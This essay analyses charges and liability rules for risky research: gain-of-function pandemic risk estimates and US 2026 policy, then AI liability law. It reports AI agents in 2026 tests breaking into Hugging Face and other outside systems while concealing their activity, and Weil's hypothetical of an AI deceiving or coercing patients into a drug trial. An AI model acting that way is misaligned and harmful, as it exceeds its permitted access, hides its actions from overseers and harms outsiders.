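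Assessors would need accident records, but a charge could make these less reliable by giving laboratories a reason to hide near misses. The proposed remedy is to ignore recent accidents when setting the price, or to forbid insurers to raise premiums after a report. Either approach protects reporting but discards some of the best evidence about which laboratories are careless. US records may soon improve. A draft policy from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, would require the institutions it supports to report every incident in laboratories at the two highest of the four biosafety levels, according to an NIH summary (2026). The consultation on the draft closed in October 2026.

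### A worked example

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby published the figures that a charge would need. They started with four staff infections over 2,044 laboratory-years in US laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second highest, or about 0.2 per cent a year for each laboratory. Models of influenza gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one such infection would spread widely, so the chance of causing a pandemic was 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year. Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population, which was about 7 billion in 2014. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that 1 to 60 per cent of those infected would die.

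The expected deaths per laboratory-year are therefore

low: 0.0001 × (0.24 × 7 billion × 0.01) = 0.0001 × 16.8 million = 1,680

high: 0.001 × (0.38 × 7 billion × 0.60) ≈ 0.001 × 1.6 billion = 1.6 million

The article gives a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths in a pandemic, which does not match its own inputs. However, its expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year is close to these results. At $9 million per death, the US figure used earlier, each laboratory would owe between $15 billion and $14 trillion a year. Most of the victims would live in poorer countries, where governments use lower values per death, but even at $1 million per death the charge would start at $1.7 billion a year.

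The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam had done some of the disputed experiments, called the risk negligible. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he pointed out that none of the four infections involved a virus, and so began with a rate below 1 in 70,000 per person-year. He then cut this rate by a factor of ten for airtight cabinets and trained staff, by 65 per cent for vaccination and by 80 per cent for prompt antiviral treatment. For ten workers, this gave less than one infection in a million years. He also divided the chance that an infection would spread by 100 because vaccinated and treated staff would shed less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by two because the virus had adapted to ferrets and not to people.

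The table applies the same death tolls and the same $9 million to both sets of probabilities.

| Per laboratory-year | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a staff infection | 0.2% | Below 0.0001% |
| Chance that an infection spreads widely | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Chance of a pandemic | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2.5 to 30 in a trillion |
| Expected deaths | 1,680 to 1.6 million | 0.00004 to 0.05 |
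| Charge | $15 billion to $14 trillion | $380 to $430,000 |

The charge falls by a factor of more than 30 million. Fouchier also considered the death tolls unrealistically high, so the gap between the two sides is even wider. Most of the difference comes from their estimates of the chance of spread. If an assessor accepted Fouchier's infection rate but kept Lipsitch and Inglesby's chance of spread, the charge would still be at least $7.6 million a year.

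Fouchier's estimate depends on several safeguards working independently. An unnoticed infection would defeat both antiviral treatment and quarantine, so multiplying their separate effects understates the risk. Fouchier acknowledged that the factor of ten for cabinets and training was an assumption. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets”*, objected to counting everyone with access to a laboratory, because some spend little time there. They preferred records from a US government institute, which showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1 per cent for each full-time worker per year. However, they had conceded in 2014 that enhanced containment and vaccination might make their own estimate too high, and that a virus that spreads among ferrets might not spread among people.

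In a letter included in NIH's *Combined Public Comments May 2015* (2015), another critic, Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, complained that Fouchier had defended the low probability without addressing the expected deaths. This is the right objection when setting a charge, because even a small probability of millions of deaths can be expensive.

Gryphon's estimate falls between the two. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon's work implied a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance each year that an accident in this field in the United States would cause a pandemic, and estimated that an escaped natural influenza virus would kill 4 million to 80 million people. Multiplying these figures gives 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year, or $720 million to $720 billion for the whole field. In 2014 officials identified 18 NIH projects that might fall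 under a funding pause. If the charge were divided equally among 18 projects, each would owe $40 million to $40 billion a year.

Even an independent assessor's estimates therefore range from a sum that a rich funder might conceivably pay to one that would end the research. Better data would narrow that range. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017), written by two of Gryphon's staff, called for more basic research on how accidents happen. Pricing might encourage such studies, because a laboratory that could prove its methods safer would pay less.

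The benefits could also be large enough to justify a very high charge. Lutter (2021), in *Pandemic Preparedness*, cites an estimate that pandemic influenza kills an average of 720,000 people a year over the long run. Research that lowered this toll by 1 per cent would save 7,200 lives a year, more than the 1,680 expected deaths at the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that the H5N1 experiments would save lives this way, because nobody had ever identified a pandemic strain before it began to spread. Even if they were wrong, a funder with a fixed budget could not pay $15 billion, because the lives saved would bring it no revenue.

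### Leaks without proof, losses without cover, and work abroad

The insurance version depends on victims proving where an outbreak began. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England through poorly maintained drains. Investigators found the source, but Farquhar and colleagues report that prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any specific party had been negligent. Governments paid for the slaughter of animals, and farmers bore the cost of lost business. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove negligence, but they would still have to prove whose pathogen escaped.

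Victims may never be able to prove that a laboratory caused a pandemic. Fouchier wrote that nobody knows what caused the influenza epidemic of 1977, which some researchers attribute to a laboratory. A US intelligence review of COVID-19's origin in 2021 reached no definitive conclusion, as Lutter notes, and people were still arguing about it in 2026. If victims could prove the source of only one laboratory-made pandemic in ten, insurers would expect to pay for a tenth of the harm, and competition would push premiums down to match. Insurance would also not cover most deliberate misuse, because a court could rarely connect an attack to the paper that helped the attacker. Gryphon considered misuse about as serious a risk as accidents. A central charge avoids both problems by collecting the money in advance.

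Insurers could not cover the loss either. A pandemic that killed 16.8 million people would do $151 trillion of harm at $9 million per death. Farquhar and colleagues accept that liability would need a cap, and compare their scheme to the Price-Anderson Act, which requires US nuclear operators to pool more than $10 billion for losses beyond their own insurance. If the cap for laboratories were $10 billion and the chance of a pandemic were 1 in 10,000 a year, the insurer's expected payout would be $1 million a year, about 1/15,000 of the expected harm. Farquhar and colleagues hope that a large enough cap would still make laboratories more cautious, but under any cap that insurers could afford, laboratories would pay for almost none of the harm they risk.

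A central charge, like other taxes, could still reflect the full expected harm, but the victims of a pandemic would depend on whatever help their governments chose to give.

Both versions could drive research abroad. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes that three-quarters of the relevant work already takes place outside the United States. A project that moved to avoid a charge would become ten times as dangerous to the world if accidents were ten times as likely in its new country. Farquhar and colleagues expect many scientists to stay at leading laboratories, and suggest that top journals could require proof of insurance before publishing. But journals have shown little interest in this role. In a 2012 survey of 127 life-science journals, none reported having rejected a paper on security grounds. A funding ban has the same weakness as a charge, and *Zika Virus Focuses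 the Gain-of-Function Debate* warned in 2016 that a long moratorium might just move the work elsewhere.

### Pauses and reviews: the rules in 2026

Governments have handled this research by pausing and reviewing it. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop the disputed H5N1 experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The US government stopped new funding for certain experiments in October 2014. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a framework for deciding which projects to fund, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. In 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension.

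The current US rules date from 20 July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, making a vaccine less effective against it, and recreating an extinct pathogen.

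Researchers must declare whether a proposed project meets or might meet the definition. If it might, they and their institution prepare a risk-benefit assessment and a plan to keep the work outside the banned category. A new independent body then aims to advise the funding agency within 90 days. It can also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project carries no such risk. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. The policy does not ban privately funded work, but institutions with federal life-science grants must report it each year.

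NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, keeps projects already flagged as potentially dangerous paused until NIH sets its own detailed requirements. The policy set a mid-November 2026 deadline for those requirements.

The policy in effect blocks dangerous research that uses federal money but leaves the same research unrestricted when it uses private money. A charge written into law could apply to both, and could distinguish between pathogens more finely than a ban. About half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). A charge based on pandemic risk would probably have been small for these projects, and they could have continued.

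Scientists have criticised the new definition for different reasons. In an article republished by Huxiu, Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, warns that the policy might be too lax or too strict because it is so unclear how it will work in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expected it to discourage infectious-disease research in general. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful work. A charge would not end the argument over definitions, because officials would still have to decide which experiments it covers.

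For enhanced influenza viruses, a charge has little advantage over a yes-or-no decision. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, no funder could pay the charge, while at Fouchier's lowest it would be only about $380 a year. The assessor's choice of estimate therefore determines whether the project goes ahead, and a review body makes the same choice more openly by allowing or refusing it. A charge is more useful for work with a moderate risk, where assessors can agree on a rough figure and a laboratory can lower it by changing its methods.

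### Fines enforced by bounty hunters

A more decentralised proposal would leave detection to the public. Extinction Bounties, a policy website, proposes very large statutory fines for activities that threaten humanity, such as trying to create a superbug in a gain-of-function laboratory. The offender would also pay a bounty to anyone in the world whose evidence led to a conviction. According to the website, people in the field would buy insurance against the fines, and insurers would raise premiums for clients who behaved suspiciously.

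The fine would apply to the activity itself, so nobody would need to wait for a pandemic or trace its source. Bounties could make smaller fines effective. Suppose a forbidden project is worth $5 million to a laboratory. If inspectors would catch it 2 per cent of the time, the fine must exceed $250 million to deter it. If bounties for colleagues who report the project raised that chance to 50 per cent, a fine of just over $10 million would be enough.

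According to the website, insurance would cover the risk of false accusations. Insurance could pay for a scientist's defence, but it would not restore a reputation or the months lost to a trial. Bounty hunters might also fabricate evidence, break into laboratories, or wait for a small offence to become a large one before reporting it. The evidence could be hazardous if it described how to make the pathogen. Scientists would discuss near misses less freely if they feared that colleagues might report them. A laboratory in a country without the law would face no fine.

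An insurance policy that paid the fine for deliberate wrongdoing would weaken the deterrent, and courts often refuse to enforce such cover. But without insurance, an offender could lose no more than its assets. The premium would also depend on the chance of conviction, so a laboratory could lower its premium by hiding its work better.

The 2026 policy already contains a milder version of private enforcement. Grant recipients must confirm that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, and materiality is a condition for liability under the False Claims Act. The Act lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. A scientist who knew that a colleague had falsely declared a project harmless could therefore profit from exposing the falsehood. Unlike an open bounty, such a suit begins under seal, and the government can take it over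 or ask the court to dismiss it.

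## Writing a liability rule for harm done by AI

Liability is more practical for AI than for a laboratory leak, because an AI developer often has logs that tie an accident to its system. But the United States has no general federal statute on liability for harm done by AI, so victims rely mainly on state tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) does harm, or how careful its developer must be. The European Union has revised its law on defective products to cover AI, and member states must apply the new rules from 9 December 2026.

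### Fault or strict liability

The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how much of a risky activity a company undertakes as well as how carefully it does so. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) models both effects. Suppose a company carries out z units of an activity, gains u(z) from them and spends x on care for each unit. If p(x) is the chance that a unit causes an accident and h is the harm, the net benefit to society is

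u(z) − z(x + p(x)h)

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, so it maximises the same sum. Under negligence, a company that takes the care the court requires, x*, owes nothing, so it maximises u(z) − zx*. It takes the right amount of care but does too much of the activity.

Suppose a developer tests AI agents that can hack. Each test has a 2 per cent chance of a break-in that does $500,000 of harm to an outside company. Better isolation costs $3,000 per test and lowers the chance to 0.4 per cent, which cuts the expected harm from $10,000 to $2,000. The developer would pay for isolation under strict liability, and also under negligence if a court would treat going without it as careless. The developer values its first test of the year at about $20,000 and each further test at $100 less. Under negligence it runs 170 tests, stopping when another would be worth only the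 $3,000 that isolation costs. Under strict liability each test also costs it $2,000 in expected damages, for a total of $5,000, so it stops at 150. The extra 20 tests are worth $80,000 to the developer, but they cost $60,000 in isolation and do $40,000 of expected harm to others.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts applying negligence also overlook many decisions that affect safety. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether an AI developer had run the standard tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. If someone then got around the model's safeguards and used it to run a scam, the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were weak. Strict liability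 gives a developer a reason to invent precautions that no court yet requires, which is a large advantage in a field where researchers are still working out best practices.

Many rules that lawyers call strict still require the victim to prove that a product was defective. The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, includes both negligence and this kind of strict liability. A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable care over a system's design, but the victim would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The developer would also be strictly liable for selling a system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, even if it had taken all possible care. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, relies on a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes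 & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) makes a manufacturer strictly liable if its product is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. However, a manufacturer is not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. The defence may matter a great deal for AI, because nobody can predict everything a new model will do.

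### Product or service

American product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have applied it inconsistently to software, according to the findings in the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for US states. Someone harmed by a chatbot usually has to show that the company behaved carelessly if the chatbot is classified as a service, but can argue that its design was defective if it is classified as a product.

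In the best-known American case, Garcia v. Character.AI, a mother sued over the death of her son, who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The court allowed her product liability claim to proceed in 2025. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court accepted that the app could be a product and that the claim concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. The ruling came at an early stage and the parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

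The AI LEAD Act would settle the classification by defining AI systems as products. The EU directive already treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

Courts have also disagreed about whether a warning excuses a false answer. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026). In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement, but a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors.

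If a warning is a complete defence, a developer has more reason to write warnings than to prevent mistakes. Checking an answer is sometimes the easiest precaution, so there is a case for making a user who ignored a clear warning bear some of the loss. This argument does not apply to a person whom the answer defames, who cannot check it before someone else reads it.

### Which harms count

A developer has no financial reason to prevent harms that a liability rule leaves out, unless another law covers them. The EU directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property that people use only for work, and data that they use for work even if they also use it privately. It also excludes purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim. The AI LEAD Act lists many more harms, including financial loss, damage to reputation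 and emotional distress.

Two newer proposals are narrower. After the break-ins of 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which covers only hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes its provisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model state bill that covers only catastrophes.

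| Rule | Standard | Harms that count | Who may have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive (law) | Strict, if the product was defective | Death, injury, and damage to personal property and data | Manufacturers, including makers of defective components; importers; anyone who substantially modifies the product |
| AI LEAD Act (Senate bill) | Negligence, and strict liability for defects | Also financial, reputational and emotional harm | Developers, and in some cases deployers |
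| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senate bill) | Fault, with different tests for developers and operators | Damage or loss from hacking | Developers and operators of agents |
| ARCH Act (model state bill) | Strict, with no need for a defect | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, over $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Developers that have trained a model with more than about 10²⁶ operations |

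A liability rule that lists many kinds of harm can also make a company pay too much. If an AI agent shuts down a shop's website for a day and customers buy from a rival, the shop's loss is partly the rival's gain, so damages for every lost sale would exceed the loss to society. This is one reason American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

The ARCH Act's thresholds create a different problem. At $9 million per death, 99 deaths would be $891 million of harm outside the Act, but a hundredth would bring all $900 million within it. Ordinary tort law would still apply below the threshold. The Act also adds up deaths, injuries and property damage from all of a developer's models over twelve months, so a series of small accidents could count as a catastrophe. It gives the right to sue to "any person suffering catastrophic harm", but the thresholds describe the combined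 losses of many people. A legislature should state that each victim may sue once the total passes the threshold.

### Proving that the AI caused the harm

Victims of an AI accident may know what happened to them but not why the system did it. The difficulty of proving their case weakens the developer's incentive to take care, just as a low chance of being sued does. Suppose a $5,000 precaution removes a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million accident. It would save the developer $3,000 in expected damages if victims could prove their case 30 per cent of the time, but $8,000 if a rule raised their success rate to 80 per cent.

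The EU directive makes proof easier for claimants. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. The AI LEAD Act would let a court infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and did not result solely from something else.

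Making claims easier to prove also leads to more mistaken judgments. A developer that has to pay for accidents its system did not cause cannot avoid those payments by making the system safer, but it can by leaving the market. Good records reduce both mistaken findings of liability and mistaken rejections of valid claims. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Marius Hobbhahn of the research group Apollo Research recommended that developers preserve the written reasoning that agents produce as they work, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A rule that presumes a defect when a company fails to produce its records would discourage companies from deleting them.

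The European Commission had also planned to help victims who sue for negligence. Its proposed AI Liability Directive (2022) would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty of care, courts could also have presumed that this breach influenced what the AI did. The claimant would still have had to prove that the AI's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Negligence claims over AI therefore remain under 27 sets of national rules. This matters most for harms that the product directive leaves out, such as discrimination by a hiring system or a business's financial losses.

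### Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and user

A developer decides how to train and test a model. A deployer, a business that puts the model to use, decides what the model may do without approval, and a user gives it instructions. A good rule gives each of them a reason to take the precautions they can take most cheaply.

Suppose a business uses an AI agent to make payments, with a 1 per cent chance of a mistake that costs outsiders $1 million. For $2,000, the business could have an employee approve large payments, which would halve the risk and reduce expected harm by $5,000. If only the developer is liable, the business gains nothing from this precaution. The developer could require it by contract or offer a $5,000 discount to customers who adopt it, but either method works only if the developer can check that they comply.

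The proposals divide responsibility very differently:

- The AI LEAD Act focuses on developers. A deployer is liable like a developer if it substantially modifies a system or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise, a court must dismiss the claim against the deployer on request, provided that the developer is in court and able to pay. A deployer that is merely careless fits neither category, although state negligence law might still apply.
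- The ARCH Act places strict liability on frontier developers alone. A victim could collect the full amount from any frontier developer that contributed to the model, and that developer could then recover shares from the others. Developers could not use contracts to make their customers reimburse them.
- The AI Agent Accountability Act covers developers that fail to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking, if they knew or should have known that their agents could hack. It also covers operators that know their agents will recklessly cause damage by hacking.
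- The institute's model product liability bill allows claims against developers, distributors and deployers together, with each party's share based on its contribution to the harm, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2026).
- A bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis goes in the opposite direction. PYMNTS reports that it would protect developers from liability when licensed professionals use their systems, if the developers publish a model card (a description of the model) and key design specifications. A doctor who relied on a bad recommendation would then bear more of the responsibility.

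A defendant might also try to blame the AI by arguing that it acted autonomously. California has barred this defence since January 2026 for companies that developed, modified or used the AI system. Both of the institute's model bills contain a similar rule. The victim may still have to prove carelessness or a defect, so removing the defence does not make the company strictly liable.

Victims can take precautions too. A company that expected full compensation for every break-in would have less incentive to update its software. Reducing damages when the victim was careless, as the EU directive permits, preserves that incentive even under strict liability.

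### The 2026 break-ins as a legal case

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that during an internal test its models had attacked the data pipelines of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). The test reached Hugging Face's production systems (TechRepublic, *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*, 2026). According to 葉, about 1,200 agents were involved, and they tried to steal data and conceal their activity. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

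Hugging Face is the most obvious plaintiff in the OpenAI case. It could seek the cost of investigating the attack, repairing its systems and replacing lost business. Its customers could sue if the agents had taken or damaged their data, but would have to show that this had harmed them.

| Legal basis | What Hugging Face would have to prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the loss | Courts often refuse damages for purely financial loss |
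| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | The test was such an activity, and the danger that made it so caused the loss | No established precedent for AI; the rule usually covers only physical harm |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the loss | OpenAI may not yet have sold the models it was testing |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law | OpenAI intentionally gained access without authorisation | No person at OpenAI told the agents to break in |
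| AI Agent Accountability Act, if enacted | OpenAI lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agents could hack | A new law would not normally cover earlier conduct |

To prove negligence, Hugging Face would need to identify a precaution OpenAI should have taken, such as closing a route to the internet or stopping agents that behaved suspiciously. OpenAI could reply that it had no reason to expect the attack, which it called "unprecedented". Each new incident makes that reply less convincing. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the lawyer Elimu Kajunju, who argues that only the first company to have such an accident could say it did not know what its agents might do. Kajunju was discussing the hacking law, which requires knowledge, but the point applies even more strongly to negligence, where it is enough that the company should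 have foreseen the danger.

Under strict liability, OpenAI's precautions would not matter. Hugging Face would still have to trace its losses to the agents, though OpenAI's own account of the incident would make that easier. Even if Hugging Face proved everything else, its claim could fail because its losses were financial, so a legislature that wants strict liability to cover hacking has to include financial losses explicitly.

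The hacking law fits these cases poorly. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to the law as now written for charges. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that reports of the incident would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". A legislature could write a liability rule that treats AI agents like employees in this way. An employer is usually liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it supervised them carefully. Under the same rule for AI agents, Hugging Face would have to prove that the agents' conduct would have been wrongful if a person had done it, but not that OpenAI had been careless.

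Several of the laws designed for AI would not help Hugging Face. It could not use the EU directive because it is a company, and its losses would probably be too small for the ARCH Act. The AI LEAD Act covers financial losses, but its tests for a dangerous design refer to the time of sale or distribution, so it might not cover a model still in testing. The ARCH Act does cover development and training as well as release.

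Representative Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hugging Face is such a third party, since it was neither OpenAI's customer nor a user of the agents.

Tests can reveal dangers before a model reaches the public, but a developer might test too little if it had to pay for every accident during testing and only for careless ones after release. Strict liability at both stages removes this distortion, because a developer that expects to pay for accidents after release has a reason to find their causes beforehand.

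### The argument over strict liability for frontier AI

Weil argues that courts should treat the development of frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability. The law professor Deven Desai also compares AI with explosives, and argues in *‘Strict liability’* that this standard would move the risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit. Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

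American courts usually ask whether an activity is uncommon and whether it creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. The first condition is fairly easy to meet, because only a few companies train frontier models. The second is harder because, although the break-ins show that agents can do unexpected harm, reasonable care would have prevented at least some of them. Checking whether a test is connected to the internet is an ordinary precaution, so the Anthropic incidents support a negligence claim better than they support strict liability. Weil's case depends more on dangers that remain after a developer has taken every precaution experts recommend, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon despite the best available safeguards.

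Courts could adopt this view without new legislation, but that might take years, and rulings might differ from state to state. The ARCH Act would settle the matter by declaring frontier development abnormally dangerous in any state that passed it. Congress could block such state laws. A House draft from June 2026 would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The AI LEAD Act would instead let states adopt stronger protections. The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules.

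#### Innovation

Critics expect heavier liability to slow useful work. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. At the September 2026 hearing, Republican senators also warned against falling behind China.

Weil replies that strict liability discourages a product only when its expected harm begins to rival its benefits, which is when society should want caution. If a model is worth $1 billion to customers and does $100 million of expected harm, the developer can pay the damages and still profit. This reply assumes that the developer can collect most of the benefits through its prices. Suppose it could collect only $200 million of the $1 billion, and the expected harm were $300 million. Strict liability would then stop a model that would leave society $700 million better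 off, before counting the cost of developing it. A negligence rule might allow the release, but it would leave victims to bear the $300 million. A government could instead keep strict liability and subsidise work with wide public benefits, but officials would have to decide which work to fund.

Competition from abroad is a weaker reason to reject strict liability, because foreign developers would owe damages under the same rule when they harmed people in the country. Weil acknowledges that these damages may be hard to collect from a developer with few assets there, and suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments.

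#### Open-weight models

A developer of an open-weight model publishes the numerical values that determine how it works, so anyone can run or change it. The developer cannot monitor or withdraw these copies. According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban such models, which they said improve defences and transparency. Strict liability could have much the same effect as a ban, because a developer that gives its model away has no sales revenue to pay damages with.

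As a partial compromise, the ARCH Act makes the developer of an open-weight model strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm that occurs within five years of release, even if someone else has modified the model. The time limit makes the risk easier to estimate but excludes later harm from copies still in use. The EU directive generally exempts developers who share software outside commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into its own product is liable for defects. This gives manufacturers a reason to test the software they use, though it does not address criminals who download a model directly.

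The case for holding the original developer liable is strongest when its decision to publish made the harm possible and a more limited release would have prevented it. The case is weaker when the criminal could easily have used another model. Weil also accepts that liability cannot cover some indirect effects. For example, if an open release helps a competitor catch up, and that competitor then rushes out an unsafe product, the victims could not plausibly sue the first developer.

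#### Users' responsibility

When someone deliberately uses an AI agent to steal, a court can hold both the thief and the developer liable, and a developer that pays the victim can seek reimbursement from the thief. Some opponents of strict liability for developers argue that people should answer for what they tell an AI to do. That is a persuasive reason to hold the thief liable, but it does not require the law to excuse the developer. The thief may have no money or be impossible to find, and the developer may be able to make the next theft harder.

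Pearson (2026), a comment in the Arizona State Law Journal, proposes a "negligence shield" for end users because AI models are so complex and unpredictable. A person who asks an agent to book a flight has little reason to expect it to break into the airline's computers. Making that person pay would discourage useful requests without making the agent safer. But a business that gives an agent its passwords and lets it run unattended has more control over the risk, and shielding the business too would remove its financial reason to supervise the agent.

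## Using damages to deter harm too large to compensate

As in Shavell's model, liability gives a developer too little reason to take care when the harm exceeds what it can pay, and this shortfall is largest for catastrophes. A large enough catastrophe might leave no working courts, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue. Such risks are uninsurable, meaning that no court could collect the damages and no insurer could cover them. Risks can be uninsurable even when the harm falls far short of extinction. Weil told Daniel Filan in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that insurance policies top out at around $10 billion, which would compensate about 1,100 deaths at $9 million each.

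The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives an example of how this weakens the incentive to take care. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns follow from Ramakrishnan's figures.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm to society | Cost plus the developer's expected loss |
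|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but under strict liability a developer would choose the basic one, because the developer can lose no more than $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better in such cases, since a developer that takes reasonable care may escape liability altogether. On these figures, negligence would work better if courts required the advanced regime, which the developer would adopt because $50 million with no liability is cheaper than $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive regime, the developer would keep the basic one, as it would under strict liability, and accept the risk of bankruptcy.

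The law on deaths leaves another gap. In almost every US state, an estate can sue for what the person suffered before dying, and close relatives can sue for what they lost, but nobody can sue for the value of the life to the person who died. Weil points out that damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero even in theory, because there would be no medical bills, suffering or bereaved relatives. Weil doubts that a court would reach that conclusion, but wants legislatures to include the value of the lost life in damages.

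### Charging for the near miss

Punitive damages are money a court awards beyond the victim's loss to punish or deter. Economists see a use for them when some injurers are never sued. If victims win compensation in only one case out of four, an award of four times the loss in that case restores the incentive to take care. In the 1990s, Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky argued for setting punitive damages this way.

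*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) extends the idea to catastrophes that have not happened. Courts would charge developers for uninsurable risk after near misses, incidents that do a compensable amount of harm but come from the same kind of failure as a possible catastrophe. In Weil's main example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, but it could not have been certain that a system willing to do this would fail in such a limited way. If releasing the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe a millionth of the loss extinction would cause. With 8 billion lives valued at $10 million each, the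 developer would owe $80 billion, before counting future generations.

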